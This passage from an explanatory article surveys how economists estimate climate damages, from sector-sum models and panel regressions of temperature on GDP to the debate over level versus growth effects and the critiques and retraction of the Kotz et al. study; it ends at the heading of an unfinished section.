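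Adding up damages by sector counts any harm nobody has costed as zero. GIVE leaves out lost working hours, conflict, migration and biodiversity. Rennert and colleagues think that including them would probably raise their $185 estimate, though adaptation could offset part of the increase. Other teams have filled some of the gaps. *Estimation of climate change damage functions for 140 regions* (Roson and Sartori, 2015) estimates the effect of heat on labor productivity along with five other effects, and a model called DSCIM covers much the same harms as GIVE plus working hours lost to heat. But most of the research on narrower harms, from kidney disease to dirty drinking water after floods, hasn't yet been included in the models. Even for Britain, which has unusually many studies, Rising, Khurana, Dietz and colleagues (2026) had to develop a new framework to get a more complete total, described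 in *Comprehensive national climate damage assessments framework applied to the UK*.

Two damage totals can also agree without both being complete. De Bruin and colleagues count river floods, labor and tourism but not crop losses, while GIVE counts crops but none of those three. Yet de Bruin and colleagues' damage curve closely matches one that Howard and Sterner pooled from the wider literature, and replacing GIVE's sectors with pooled curves changes its average cost by only −18% to +11%. Since each list omits something large that the other includes, at least one total must be incomplete, and probably both are.

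Kopits and colleagues provide some evidence of the shortfall for the United States. They compared the market losses in sector models with those in statistical studies of GDP, which should pick up the effect of temperature on every industry at once. The GDP studies implied larger losses. The sector models may be missing industries, or the GDP studies may overstate the effect of warming, and the comparison can't show which.

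Adding up damages by sector also assumes that the harms don't affect one another. Heat that damages a crop also slows the people harvesting it, and a power cut does more harm in a heat wave than in a mild week. Chepeliev and van der Mensbrugghe, in a conference summary of their trade model, report that lower yields alone explain less than 15% of the damage to farming. Yields and labor productivity together explain less than two-thirds, and the rest comes through other channels and other markets. Interactions can also reduce total damage, since drought can't destroy crops on land already lost to the sea. A model that estimates each harm separately and adds the results can't show which effect is larger.

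## Estimating damages from past weather and economic growth

Researchers who add up damages by sector have to know in advance which harms matter. Other economists instead measure how a country's total output has differed between hot and cool years. If heat spoils harvests, slows factory workers or helps to topple governments, the effect should appear in GDP even if nobody thought to look for it. But this method gives little information about which harm is responsible, and it misses harms that GDP doesn't measure.

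### Warm countries and cold countries

The simplest statistical method is a cross-sectional comparison of incomes in warm and cold places at a single date. Dell, Jones and Olken (2012), in *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth*, found that in 2000 each extra degree of average temperature was associated with about 8% lower income per person. If heat caused the whole difference, 3°C of local warming would cut a country's income by more than a fifth.

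One advantage of the comparison is that it already allows for adaptation, since hot countries have had centuries to get used to heat. But warm and cold countries also differ in their history, laws and governments. Qatar and Kuwait are hot and rich because they have oil, while Mongolia and North Korea are cold and poor, and both have a communist history. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu argue that institutions explain much of the difference in income between countries. If they are right, the 8% figure is a poor guide to the cost of warming, because warming France by 10°C would not give it the institutions of Mali.

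Researchers can try to control for institutions, but only for those that someone has measured. If climate helped shape those institutions, controlling for them removes part of climate's effect from the estimate.

### Comparing each country with itself

A panel regression follows many countries over many years, and compares each country's hotter years with its own cooler ones. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*, use this equation:

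gᵢₜ = β₁Tᵢₜ + β₂Tᵢₜ² + λ₁Pᵢₜ + λ₂Pᵢₜ² + μᵢ + νₜ + θᵢt + φᵢt² + εᵢₜ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| gᵢₜ | Growth of GDP per person in country i in year t |
| β₁Tᵢₜ + β₂Tᵢₜ² | Effect of the country's average temperature in that year |
| λ₁Pᵢₜ + λ₂Pᵢₜ² | Effect of the country's rainfall in that year |
| μᵢ | Country fixed effect: a constant for each country, which absorbs whatever doesn't change there, such as geography |
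| νₜ | Year fixed effect: a constant for each year, which absorbs shocks common to all countries, such as a world recession |
| θᵢt + φᵢt² | Country trend: a smooth path for each country's growth rate, which absorbs gradual changes such as an aging population |
| εᵢₜ | Everything else |

T is now the local temperature of one country, whereas in DICE it is the warming of the whole Earth. The equation includes rainfall because it tends to vary with temperature, and without it the estimated effect of heat could include the effects of drought. The equation omits investment and political stability because heat may affect both, so holding them constant would hide part of the damage. Burke and colleagues use growth instead of the level of GDP because each year's GDP is so close to the last that regressions on the level can produce relationships that don't exist.

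The fixed effects and trends remove most of the variation in temperature. Leaving the trends aside, if Mali has a year 0.7°C hotter than its average while the world is 0.2°C hotter than usual, the regression uses only the remaining 0.5°C. It compares this with how far Mali's growth departed from its usual path.

The remaining temperature departures are small. In the data Dell and colleagues use, temperature is more than 0.5°C from the country's average in 30% of country-years. After they remove year effects specific to each region and to poor countries, the share falls to 15%, and fewer than 2% of country-years are more than 1°C away. They report a standard deviation of 0.50°C for the remaining variation, although these shares imply a value closer to 0.4°C.

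This leftover variation supports a causal reading because it is close to random with respect to the economy. A country's laws and history barely change from one year to the next, and its output can't make a particular year unusually hot. Burke and colleagues describe the ideal experiment as warming one of two identical countries. In place of the second country, the comparison uses the same country's cooler years.

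Dell and colleagues also found that next year's temperature does not predict this year's growth. If it did, that would suggest some hidden trend was driving both. However, the method does not capture any harm that strikes every country at once, such as a worldwide jump in food prices, because year fixed effects remove it.

### Hot years in poor and rich countries

Dell and colleagues studied 125 countries between 1950 and 2003. They assumed that temperature has a linear effect on growth, and estimated that effect separately for poor countries, meaning those below the median income when they entered the data. In poor countries, a year 1°C hotter than usual cut growth by about 1.3 percentage points, for example from 3% to 1.7%. In rich countries, the estimated effect was a gain of 0.26 points with a standard error of 0.31, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rainfall had little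 effect in either group.

The harm in poor countries went well beyond farming. In a year 1°C hotter than usual, growth in industrial output fell by about two percentage points, and the chance of an irregular change of leader, such as a coup, rose by 4.4 points from its usual 4.5%. Dell and colleagues also compared 1970–1985 with 1986–2000 and found that growth in poor countries fell by an extra 1.9 points for each additional degree of warming. That estimate is noisy and is no longer statistically significant with controls for region, but it suggests that people don't adapt quickly to heat.

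Burke and colleagues question whether the loss to world output is modest and whether it should shrink as poor countries get richer. Both conclusions follow from the assumption that only poor countries suffer. The loss is then modest because those countries produce a small part of world output.

### The curve with a peak at 13°C

Burke and colleagues analyzed 6,584 observations from 166 countries between 1960 and 2010, allowing the effect of temperature to be nonlinear. They found that growth in output per person peaks at an average annual temperature of about 13°C, close to that of France. A warm year raises growth in colder countries and lowers it in hotter ones, and the harm increases with the country's temperature.

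Barker (2024), who suspects the relationship is spurious, gives the coefficients in full in the critical comment *Global Non-Linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production*. β₁ is 0.0127184 and β₂ is −0.0004871, so the curve peaks at −β₁ ÷ (2β₂), or 13.1°C. The same two coefficients determine the effect of warming at any point on the curve.

| Country's average temperature | Change in growth from a year 1°C hotter | Change in yearly growth after 3°C of local warming |
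|---|---|---|
| 5°C | +0.8 percentage points | +1.9 percentage points |
| 10°C | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| 15°C | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| 20°C | −0.7 | −2.5 |
| 25°C | −1.2 | −3.9 |

Burke and colleagues attribute the shape of the curve to the effects of temperature on individual days. Crop yields and working hours hold up until the temperature reaches a threshold somewhere between 20°C and 30°C, and then fall steeply. A country's year includes hours on both sides of that threshold. Suppose output rises by 0.2% for each degree up to 25°C and falls by 1% for each degree above it. An extra degree all year then raises output if fewer than one in six working hours are above 25°C, and lowers it if more are. Annual output therefore peaks at an average temperature well below 25°C and declines gradually after that, even though losses on any one day begin abruptly at 25°C.

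The curve also explains why Dell and colleagues found no effect in rich countries. Rich countries lie on both sides of the peak, so a straight line fitted to them is flat, while most poor countries are hotter than the peak temperature.

The two teams disagree about why poor countries suffer more. Dell and colleagues separated the effect of being poor from the effect of being hot and found that poverty mattered. Burke and colleagues allowed the effect of a hot year to vary with both average temperature and average income, and found that temperature mattered and income made almost no difference. If poverty is the cause, economic growth will protect people, but if heat is the cause, getting richer will help little and countries that are temperate now will face the same losses as they warm.

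Few countries are both hot and rich, so there is too little data to determine whether rich and poor countries respond alike to high temperatures. Burke and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that they do, but they also could not reject a zero effect of high temperatures when they considered rich countries alone. They estimated an 80% likelihood that warming hurts hot rich countries.

### From the curve to a projection for 2100

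Turning the curve into a forecast takes five steps:

1. Find each country's average temperature in 1980–2010 and its place on the curve.
2. Raise that temperature in a straight line to the level that climate models give for 2100. Under RCP8.5, the high-emission scenario, the increase from 2010 averages 4.3°C when weighted by population, and ranges from 2.7°C to 5.8°C between countries.
3. For each year, subtract the curve's value at the old temperature from its value at the new one. The result is the change in that year's growth.
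4. Add this change to the growth the country would have had without warming, which comes from a socioeconomic scenario, and compound it: income this year = income last year × (1 + growth without warming + change due to warming).
5. Add up all countries' incomes with and without warming, and compare the totals.

Barker works through the calculation for Burkina Faso, which starts at 28.07°C and warms by 4.5°C. In the first year it loses less than 0.1 percentage points of growth. Its temperature passes 30°C around 2050, and from then on the loss stays at 3.0 points a year, because Burke and colleagues hold the loss constant above 30°C, since no country in their data has had a hotter year. By 2100 the country would be growing at 1.7% a year without warming in this scenario, so with warming its income per person shrinks by 1.3% a year. Compounded over 90 years, these losses leave Burkina Faso's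 income in 2100 about 87% below its no-warming baseline. The calculation assumes that lost growth is never recovered. Historical data neither confirm nor rule out such a growth effect.

In the main projection, global income per person in 2100 is 23% lower than it would be without warming, assuming RCP8.5 emissions and the fast economic growth of SSP5. Warming leaves 77% of countries poorer than they would otherwise be. Only 5% end up poorer than they were in 2010, but that share rises to 43% in a scenario with slow growth. Average income in the poorest 40% of countries is 75% lower than it would be without warming, while the richest 20% gain slightly.

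Burke and colleagues' estimates are very uncertain. In the main version of their model, there is a 29% chance that the world gains from warming. Across the versions they tried, the chance of losing more than 20% of income ranges from 44% to 88%.

Their global loss rises roughly in a straight line with global temperature, unlike the quadratic curve in DICE. Gains in cold countries partly offset losses in hot ones, and the average effect of further warming changes little as all countries warm. Half as much warming would cause about half the loss, or 12% of income, compared with 6% under a quadratic curve. Replacing RCP8.5 with a more plausible scenario therefore reduces this estimate by a smaller proportion than it reduces the DICE estimate.

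### What the projection assumes

The first assumption is that a permanently warmer climate does the same harm each year as one hot year did in the past. Kopits and colleagues identify this as the key assumption in the projection. Farmers can change their crops if every summer is hot, but not for a single unexpected hot summer. Permanent heat can also do harm that one hot year doesn't, such as drying out groundwater and degrading soil.

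Dell and colleagues calculate that a loss of 1.3 percentage points of growth per degree would produce the 8% gap in income per degree between hot and cold countries in about seven years. Hot countries have been hot for far longer than that, so they would be much poorer than they are if a permanent extra degree cut their growth by 1.3 points every year. Adaptation or some form of catching up must therefore offset much of the loss. This seems a strong reason to doubt projections that add up the effect of hot years for a century. Dell and colleagues also write that short-run estimates alone can't give precise predictions about future climate change.

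Burke and colleagues reply that their curve already includes some adaptation. They project that as a country warms from 13°C to 18°C, it will come to respond to temperature like countries that are at 18°C now and have had a long time to adjust. This is a fair point, but it relies on differences between countries, which brings back some of the problems of the cross-sectional comparison.

The projection also assumes no new kinds of adaptation. Burke and colleagues support this assumption by showing that the curve is nearly the same for 1960–1989 and 1990–2010, even though countries became richer and better equipped. This evidence is relevant but limited, because the world warmed by only about 1°C over the period and people would have stronger reasons to adapt to 4°C.

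Another assumption is that the curve holds outside the range of past experience. Most countries would warm to temperatures that some other country already has, but for the hottest countries, the data contain no examples of the temperatures they would reach. Burke and colleagues call their 30°C limit conservative because losses would be larger if the curve kept falling. Even temperate countries would warm far beyond their own experience. In the data of Dell and colleagues, the gap between a country's hottest and coldest years averages 2.2°C, about half the projected warming.

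The assumption that cold countries gain from warming has the weakest support. Burke and colleagues find a gain when they count only the effect of temperature in the same year. When they add the effects of the previous five years, the estimate for one extra degree in a country at 5°C changes from a gain of 0.8 percentage points to a loss of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.7. The estimate for a country at 25°C changes much less, from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a loss of 0.9.

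These gains matter for the global total because many cold countries are rich. A version with delayed effects and separate curves for rich and poor countries gives a global loss of about half of world income, 2.2 times the main estimate of 23%, and the data can't determine which version is right. Later work also casts doubt on the gains. *Climate damage projections beyond annual temperature* (2024), which uses six climate indicators, including measures of variability and extremes, finds that every country loses income at 3°C of global warming.

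None of these calculations includes harm from rising seas, since past variation in yearly temperature contains little information about it.

### Damage from departures from the norm

Under the Burke curve, a hot country keeps losing growth for as long as it stays hotter than it used to be. Another group of economists ties damage to how far a country's temperature departs from its norm, the average over recent decades. This approach assumes people get used to a new climate, so damage depends on the pace of warming, and cold countries lose too. A country that warms by 0.03°C a year is always nearly half a degree hotter than its average over the previous 30 years. If the warming stops, the norm catches up and growth recovers, though the income already lost doesn't come back.

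Matthew Kahn and colleagues used this approach in 2021 to estimate that warming of 0.04°C a year would lower world income per person by more than 7% by 2100. Two members of that team, Mohaddes and Raissi, extended the work to the newer emission scenarios in *Rising temperatures, melting incomes* (2025). They estimate losses for 174 countries and find that world income per person could fall by up to 24% by 2100 under high emissions.

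| Scenario | Change in world income by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Paris Agreement, warming of 0.01°C a year | +0.25% |
| Moderate emissions (SSP2-4.5) | about −2.5% |
| High emissions, little adaptation (SSP3-7.0) | up to −11% |
| Very high emissions, no adaptation (SSP5-8.5) | up to −24% |

Mohaddes and Raissi's 24% loss is close to the 23% found by Burke and colleagues, but the losses are spread differently across countries. Burke and colleagues estimate that warming makes cold countries richer, while Mohaddes and Raissi find losses in cold countries as well as hot ones. Eos reports that the United States would lose nearly a third of its income per person in the most extreme scenario. Hot and poor countries do worst in both studies.

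The small gain under the Paris Agreement probably comes from the choice of baseline. Eos describes the results as comparisons both with a world without climate change and with the 1960–2014 warming trend. Warming of 0.01°C a year is slower than that trend, so it can appear as a gain even if it does harm. If the 2.5% loss under moderate emissions is also measured against that trend, it understates the total loss from warming.

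*Macroeconomic Consequences of Sustained Warming* (Centorrino, Massetti and colleagues, 2026) covers 195 countries from 1960 to 2022. It finds that when temperatures rise by 0.01°C a year above the norm, annual growth in world income per person is 0.05 percentage points lower for as long as the rise continues. The estimated effect is 70% larger when countries' responses are allowed to differ than when all countries are assumed to respond alike. No country appears immune, and how much each loses depends on how quickly it adapts.

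If this effect is proportional to the pace of warming, it implies a rough estimate of the loss in a plausible future. Warming from about 1.4°C now to 2.8°C in 2100 is a little under 0.02°C a year. That would take almost 0.1 percentage points off growth each year and leave income in 2100 about 7% lower than if warming stopped today. DICE, which also counts deaths, gives a loss of about 2% of output for the same extra warming. The 7% figure may be too low, because land, where people live, warms faster than the global average.

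### When in the year the warming comes

All of these projections use yearly average temperature, but the harm comes mostly from hot days. Researchers with daily data usually account for this by raising every day's temperature by the country's average warming for the year. This is inaccurate because seasons don't warm equally.

In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (November 2026), Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner estimate how much damage the usual method misses by ignoring the seasons. They estimated how GDP growth responds to daily temperatures in 1,659 regions within countries, then applied that response to daily climate projections. Allowing for the seasons lowers yearly growth around 2050 by a further 0.052 percentage points, with a range of 0.015 to 0.088. This adds about 16% to the damage from the usual method, so that damage must be about 0.3 points a year.

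The usual method understates the damage in the northern mid-latitudes, where summers warm faster than the year as a whole, and overstates it at high latitudes, where winters warm fastest. Using the average warming of each month instead of the whole year removes the global error, so researchers can correct it without modeling each day.

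## Whether warming lowers income once or slows growth

Burke and colleagues assume that a country never recovers the growth it loses to heat, and this assumption affects panel estimates more than any other. Kopits and colleagues combined eight published estimates of the link between temperature and GDP with the same projections of emissions, warming and growth, then compared the implied US losses in 2100. The loss is 16.5% of GDP with the Burke regression and 0.5% with a version by Newell, Prest and Sexton in which output recovers the year after a hot one.

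### The two effects in equations

Dell and colleagues write the distinction as two equations. Here y is output per person, A is productivity and T is a country's temperature, all in year t:

Level effect: yₜ = Aₜ × e^(βTₜ)

Growth effect: growth of A in year t = g + γTₜ

β is roughly the share of output that an extra degree adds or removes in the same year, for example by damaging crops. γ is the change in productivity growth for each degree, for example because heat weakens institutions or discourages investment. Both are negative if heat does harm.

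Suppose a country that would otherwise grow by 2% a year warms once, at the start of 2025, and stays warmer. If the warming has a level effect of 0.2%, income drops 0.2% below the no-warming baseline, growth then returns to 2%, and income in 2100 is still 0.2% lower. If it has a growth effect of 0.2 percentage points, the country grows by 1.8% a year. Its income in 2100 is then 3.88 times its starting level instead of 4.50 times (1.018^76 against 1.02^76), or 14% lower. At the end of 2025, income is about 0.2% below the baseline in both cases.

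The gap between a level effect and a growth effect is much wider when the climate keeps warming. Suppose a country warms steadily by 3°C between 2024 and 2100. If each degree lowers the level of income by 1%, income in 2100 is 3% lower than it would have been without the warming. If each degree instead lowers annual growth by one percentage point, the loss of growth rises from zero to three percentage points a year, and income in 2100 is about 68% lower.

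### Testing for a rebound

A single hot year can distinguish a level effect from a growth effect, because a level effect disappears when temperatures return to normal. The table shows an economy that normally grows by 2% and loses 1% of output in a year that is 1°C hotter than normal.

| | Level effect | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the hot year | 1% | 1% |
| Growth in the next year | 3% | 2% |
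| Income after that | Back on its old path | 1% lower for good |
| Coefficient on this year's temperature | −1 | −1 |
| Coefficient on last year's temperature | +1 | 0 |
| Sum of the coefficients | 0 | −1 |

Dell and colleagues' two equations combine into one that a researcher can estimate:

Growth of y in year t = g + (β + γ)Tₜ − βTₜ₋₁

Adding the coefficients on current and past temperature cancels β, the level effect, and leaves γ, the growth effect. If the sum is zero, warming has only a level effect.

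The main regression of Burke and colleagues includes only the current year's temperature, so it has no term that could capture a rebound. In *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025) simulated economies in which heat lowered output only briefly, and a regression without lagged terms still indicated a growth effect. The rebound can also take more than a year. If a fraction ρ of each year's growth carries over into the next, a pure level effect gives coefficients of β on the current year's temperature, −β(1 + ρ) on last year's, and βρ on that of the year before. These sum to zero, but a researcher who includes only one lag will not find that.

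Each added lag brings another coefficient with its own error, and these errors accumulate when the coefficients are summed. When Burke and colleagues included five lagged years, the standard error of the summed effect for a country at 5°C was 0.7 percentage points. Reducing annual growth by just 0.2 points would lower income by 14% by 2100, so the test can miss a large effect.

Researchers disagree about whether warming lowers income once or slows growth. Dell and colleagues found that the harm in poor countries lasted at least ten years, which suggests a growth effect. According to ThePrint's *How climate change affects economic growth*, researchers at the University of California, Davis, found growth effects in about 22% of the countries they analyzed. *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* (2025) uses data for regions within countries. It finds growth effects in the yearly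 figures, which imply a loss of about 35% of world income per person by 2100 from 2°C of warming, but when it compares whole decades, the global loss is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Countries that share technology

Nath and colleagues also approach the problem from another direction, by asking whether one country's growth can stay below everyone else's forever. They use a simple model of how technology spreads:

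Technology this year ∝ efficiency × (own technology last year)^(1−ω) × (frontier technology last year)^ω

A country's technology builds partly on its own past technology and partly on the frontier, which is the technology of the most advanced countries. The weight on the frontier is ω. Heat lowers a country's efficiency, which is how well it invents or adopts technology. If ω is 0, the country builds only on its own past, and a permanent loss of efficiency slows its growth forever. If ω is 1, the loss lowers its income once and doesn't change its long-run growth. If ω is between 0 and 1, the country grows more slowly than others for a while, then at the same rate again but with lower income.

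With an ω of 0.08, a country closes 8% of the gap between its income and its old income path each year. If warming costs it 0.2% of income a year, the gap widens until it reaches 2.5%, where the 8% closed each year offsets the new 0.2% loss. About half of that 2.5% loss appears within eight years. Income in 2100 would be 2.5% lower, compared with 0.2% for a pure level effect and 14% for a permanent growth effect.

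The evidence that ω is above zero comes mostly from growth since 1960. Large rich countries file many more patents than small ones, but their productivity grows no faster, as one would expect if ideas cross borders. Countries also have persistent differences in their level of productivity, but differ much less in how fast it grows. Nath and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that a country's productivity level matched the world average for 55–70% of countries, but could reject the same hypothesis about growth rates for only 2–9%. Part of this contrast may arise because growth rates are noisy. They also estimated ω directly from how strongly frontier productivity predicts productivity elsewhere, and got about 0.07.

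Hot countries are much poorer than cold ones, but between 1970 and 2019 a country 1°C hotter than another grew on average only 0.025 percentage points a year more slowly, a difference that could be due to chance. This is strong evidence against permanent growth effects, which would have made hot countries fall steadily further behind. The comparison can't rule out a slowdown at the technological frontier that affects every country at once.

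### Following a shock for ten years

To measure how long the damage lasts, Nath and colleagues use local projections, a method that the economist Òscar Jordà introduced in 2005. Instead of estimating one equation and deducing the later years from it, the researcher runs a separate regression for each year after a shock. Their version has four steps:

1. Predict each country's temperature from its recent temperatures. The part that the prediction misses is the shock.
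2. Estimate how a shock changes GDP per person in the same year, compared with the year before. Repeat this for one year later, two years later and so on up to nine.
3. Do the same for temperature, to see how much of the extra heat remains.
4. Add up the GDP effects over the ten years, and divide by the sum of the temperature effects.

The effect can differ between hot and cold countries. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) uses natural swings in global temperature instead of country temperatures and finds much larger losses.

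In a country with an average temperature of 25°C, such as India, an unexpected extra degree lowers GDP per person by about 1.1% in the same year. Five years later GDP is 1.7% below where it would otherwise have been, and the estimates show no recovery within ten years. Some of the later damage comes from later heat rather than the first hot year, because about 35% of the extra warmth remains after one year, 20% after five and 10% after ten.

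The division in the last step corrects for this. In round numbers close to theirs, GDP is 1.5% lower in each of ten years, for a total of 15, and the extra heat totals about three degree-years. Dividing 15 by 3 gives a loss of 5% for each degree of permanent warming. That is more than four times the first-year effect, but it is a one-time loss that builds up over several years.

They also ran the analysis without year fixed effects, which remove global warming from the data, and controlled instead for world growth and American productivity. In that version, hot countries lose about 3% per degree, and a cold country such as Norway gains about 2% instead of 5%. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of roughly 2 to 3.8 percentage points after ten years, and can't statistically exclude an ω of zero. The case against permanent growth effects therefore depends mostly on the history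 of national growth.

### Losses in 2099 under the three assumptions

Nath and colleagues project losses of 8–13% of world GDP in 2099 under RCP8.5, a scenario in which countries do little to cut emissions. Their detailed results are 7.7% without year fixed effects and 12.2% with them. These losses assume 3.7°C of global warming from the recent climate, or more than 4°C since pre-industrial times. If the increase is only 2°C, the loss is 3.6–5.9%.

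The table compares this projection, which uses year fixed effects, with two alternatives under the same warming. The level-effect column uses the same regressions but counts only the first-year effect. The permanent column uses Burke and colleagues' estimates.

| Change in GDP in 2099 | Level effect only | Lasting but not permanent growth effect | Permanent growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | −2.3% | −12.2% | −26.6% |
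| Sub-Saharan Africa | −4.8% | −20.6% | −86.1% |
| Asia | −4.0% | −18.0% | −73.3% |
| North America | −1.4% | −9.6% | −20.0% |
| Europe | +0.4% | +0.6% | +96.6% |

If warming permanently changes growth rates, the projected global income loss is larger than the 23% that Burke and colleagues report, probably because Nath and colleagues weight countries by an average of five growth scenarios. Most of the disagreement between projections does not show up in world totals, because a projected near doubling of European income offsets much of the loss elsewhere.

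The estimates in the middle column may be too low. In the version with year fixed effects, the estimated loss is still growing when the ten-year window ends. When Nath and colleagues used their technology model to project the later years, the global loss rose from 12.2% to 20%. The projections for hot countries are also uncertain, because about 35% of the world's people would live in countries hotter than any in the historical data.

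Permanent growth effects give even stranger results over longer periods. Mongolia, the coldest country in Dell and colleagues' data, has an average temperature of about −1.8°C. On the Burke curve, 3°C of local warming would add 3.9 percentage points to its growth every year. If it would otherwise grow by 2% a year, it would be 17 times as rich after 76 years as it would have been without warming, and about 1,800 times as rich after 200 years. These gains are implausible, and Burke and colleagues stop their projection at 2100, but nothing in a permanent growth effect would stop the gains. The same compounding produces the very large projected losses in hot countries.

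### How warming could slow growth for decades

Climate damage probably lowers income for more than a year. A government that rebuilds a flooded road has less money for a new one. Lower income also leaves less to invest, and when firms cancel research, they lose the later inventions it could have led to. Kopits and colleagues cite evidence that heat depresses investment for years. They also cite a study by Casey, Fried and Goode in which heat lowers the level of productivity but not its growth rate. In standard growth theory, losses of capital eventually stop widening the gap between income with and without warming, because investment earns higher returns where capital is scarce, and only lasting harm to innovation slows growth permanently.

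Nath and colleagues allow for some harm of this kind at the technological frontier. They assume that each country's contribution to world technology falls in line with its own losses, and they weight countries by patents. World growth then slows permanently by 0.04–0.09 percentage points a year. This adds a little under one percentage point to the loss in 2099, and the 8–13% range already includes it. They have no direct evidence that heat harms innovation in this way.

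Lasting warming could also cause harm that builds too slowly to appear in a ten-year window. Nguyen (2026), in *Persistent Temperature, Capital Structure, and the Long-Run Level of Output*, separates each country's slow temperature trend from its yearly weather and compares it with the trend in GDP across 192 countries. One degree of lasting warming is associated with about 22% lower total output in the long run. Half of that loss takes around 30 years to appear and 90% takes close to a century, so growth in any one year is only a few tenths of a percentage point lower. This is still a level effect, although over a human lifetime it would look like slower growth.

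Across all countries, most of the 22% loss comes from smaller populations, so it is not a loss of income per person. Output per person falls clearly only in advanced economies, where Nguyen traces the decline to capital rather than productivity. Buildings and power grids designed for a cooler climate may work less well in a warmer one. The result may also be partly a coincidence, because high-latitude countries have warmed fastest and many of them have had slow population growth for unrelated reasons. Nguyen's regression does not include country-specific trends, which would remove such differences.

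The best climate policy depends heavily on whether growth effects last. Rennels and colleagues built 100 versions of integrated assessment models, found the best policy for each, and calculated how much worse off the world would be if it followed one version's best policy and another version turned out to be true. On average, emitting about 500 billion tons of carbon too much did four times as much harm as emitting the same amount too little. The worst cases were mostly versions in which damage to growth persists, especially those using the Burke curve. The policy that minimizes the largest possible loss from choosing wrongly ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, almost thirty years earlier than the policy that does best on average across the models. That method does not give implausible models less weight, so the case for cutting emissions that much faster depends partly on how plausible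 one finds permanent growth effects.

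## How reliable the statistical estimates are

The argument that lasting growth effects justify cutting emissions faster depends on the quality of the regressions used to estimate those effects. Somaiya and Holden (2026), in *Why is the economic impact of climate change so uncertain?*, on the Bank of England's staff blog, found that the choice of damage function adds more uncertainty to future losses than the path of the climate does. When they applied a single damage function with level effects to the full range of plausible temperature paths, losses ranged from 0% to 7% of GDP. The range was much wider across Nath and colleagues' three assumptions about growth, even for a single temperature path.

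Some of the spread in these estimates reflects disagreement about how economies respond to heat. Some comes from weak data and from modeling choices that few readers check, as in a *Nature* study retracted in December 2025.

### The Potsdam study

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), in *The economic commitment of climate change*, projected that average income by mid-century would be 19% lower than without further climate change, almost regardless of future emissions. They put the cost at $38 trillion a year by 2049. They projected a 62% loss for 2100 under very high emissions.

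Earlier studies mostly compared whole countries. Kotz and colleagues used more than 1,600 regions in 83 countries over four decades, which gave them about ten times as many observations. They also included day-to-day swings in the weather, and estimated how long the harm from a change in climate lasts. Leaving out rainfall, the other climate variables and the way the effect depends on a region's usual climate, their equation has this form:

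Growth in year t = α₀ΔTₜ + α₁ΔTₜ₋₁ + α₂ΔTₜ₋₂ + … + fixed effects

ΔT is the change in a region's temperature from one year to the next, and the largest version of the model includes changes from up to ten years earlier. If a region warms by 1°C and stays warmer, its growth falls for as long as the α terms last and then recovers. The final income loss is the sum of the α terms. If a degree took one percentage point off growth in the year of the warming and in each of the next seven years, income would end up about 8% lower, rather than the 1% lost in the first year. This temporary growth effect lies between a pure level effect and the permanent growth effect of Burke and colleagues.

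The total was large because the model estimated that the effects of a temperature change last for years, and critics attacked this early. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long criticized the use of extreme scenarios in climate research, writes in his 2026 essay *Cargo Cult Climate Economics* that the model estimated a change in temperature did as much harm seven years later as in the first year.

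### Faulty data from one country

Nature published two critiques in August 2025. In the first, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang pointed out that the projected loss for 2100 was roughly three times as large as similar earlier estimates, and traced the excess to the data for Uzbekistan from 1995 to 1999. The regional figures contained large swings in output that don't appear in the national accounts. UzDaily gives World Bank growth rates for the country of between −0.2% and +7.7% a year. It says these cover the last 40 years, which can't be right, because output fell much faster when the Soviet Union broke up. The contrast with the regional data still holds for the late 1990s.

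*Nature journal retracts high-profile climate study after major data errors* (Kun.uz, 2025) reports that excluding Uzbekistan lowers the projected loss in 2100 from 62% to 23% and the loss in 2050 from 19% to 6%. According to *Too Big to Fail* (Pielke, 2025), the corrected losses are not statistically different from zero at any point this century.

One country out of 83 can matter this much because extreme observations have the most influence on a regression line. Suppose a data set has 35,000 observations, each for one region in one year, and temperature typically departs from normal by 0.5°C. If 70 of them (0.2%), from 14 regions over five years, wrongly recorded growth 50 percentage points too low in years that were 1°C hotter than normal, they would lower the estimated effect of a degree on growth by 0.4 percentage points (70 × 1 × 50 ÷ (35,000 × 0.5²)). A model that adds up effects over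 many years would add up several such errors.

The corrected 23% equals the main estimate of Burke, Hsiang and colleagues. Bearpark and colleagues counted the closer match with earlier work in favor of their correction. The match is reassuring about the size of the error, but it doesn't show that 23% is right, because the two studies make opposite assumptions about whether growth recovers. Hsiang told reporters that for a decade most people had considered a 20% loss by 2100 "an insanely large number", as quoted in Slashdot's *Top Journal Retracts Study Predicting Catastrophic Climate Toll*.

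### Regions that rise and fall together

Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and PIK, argued in the second critique (Schötz 2025, *Matters Arising*) that the study's data contained far less information than the number of observations suggests. Regions of one country share a currency, a government and a business cycle, so when one has a bad year the others usually do too. If a country's regions were all identical, dividing it into 20 would add no information.

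Schötz examined the residuals, the part of each region's growth that the regression does not explain. The residuals of two regions in the same country have an average correlation of 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated. The average is 0.76 in the United States and 0.79 in China. The residuals of a single region in successive years have a correlation of only 0.03. Kotz and colleagues had allowed for the negligible correlation over time but ignored the strong correlation between regions.

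By a standard formula, n observations that have a correlation of ρ with one another carry as much information about their average as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, 20 regions with a correlation of 0.65 carry as much information as 1.5 independent regions. If the regions of a country also had identical weather, the true margin of error would be about 3.7 times as wide as one that treats them as independent. Regional weather does differ somewhat, so the margin of error is actually understated by less than this.

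Schötz repeated the analysis while allowing for correlation between regions in the same country. Annual mean temperature, the most important climate variable in the study, no longer had a statistically significant effect. Losses under high and low emissions became distinguishable only after 2100, rather than in 2049 as in the original study. Selecting models by how well they predict left-out data also led to dropping most of the climate variables, and in some versions all of them.

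Schötz's results mean that researchers can't distinguish large losses from none with these data and this method, not that the damage is zero. The central projection hardly depends on how a researcher calculates the margin of error, and a very wide margin includes both possibilities.

### The revision and the retraction

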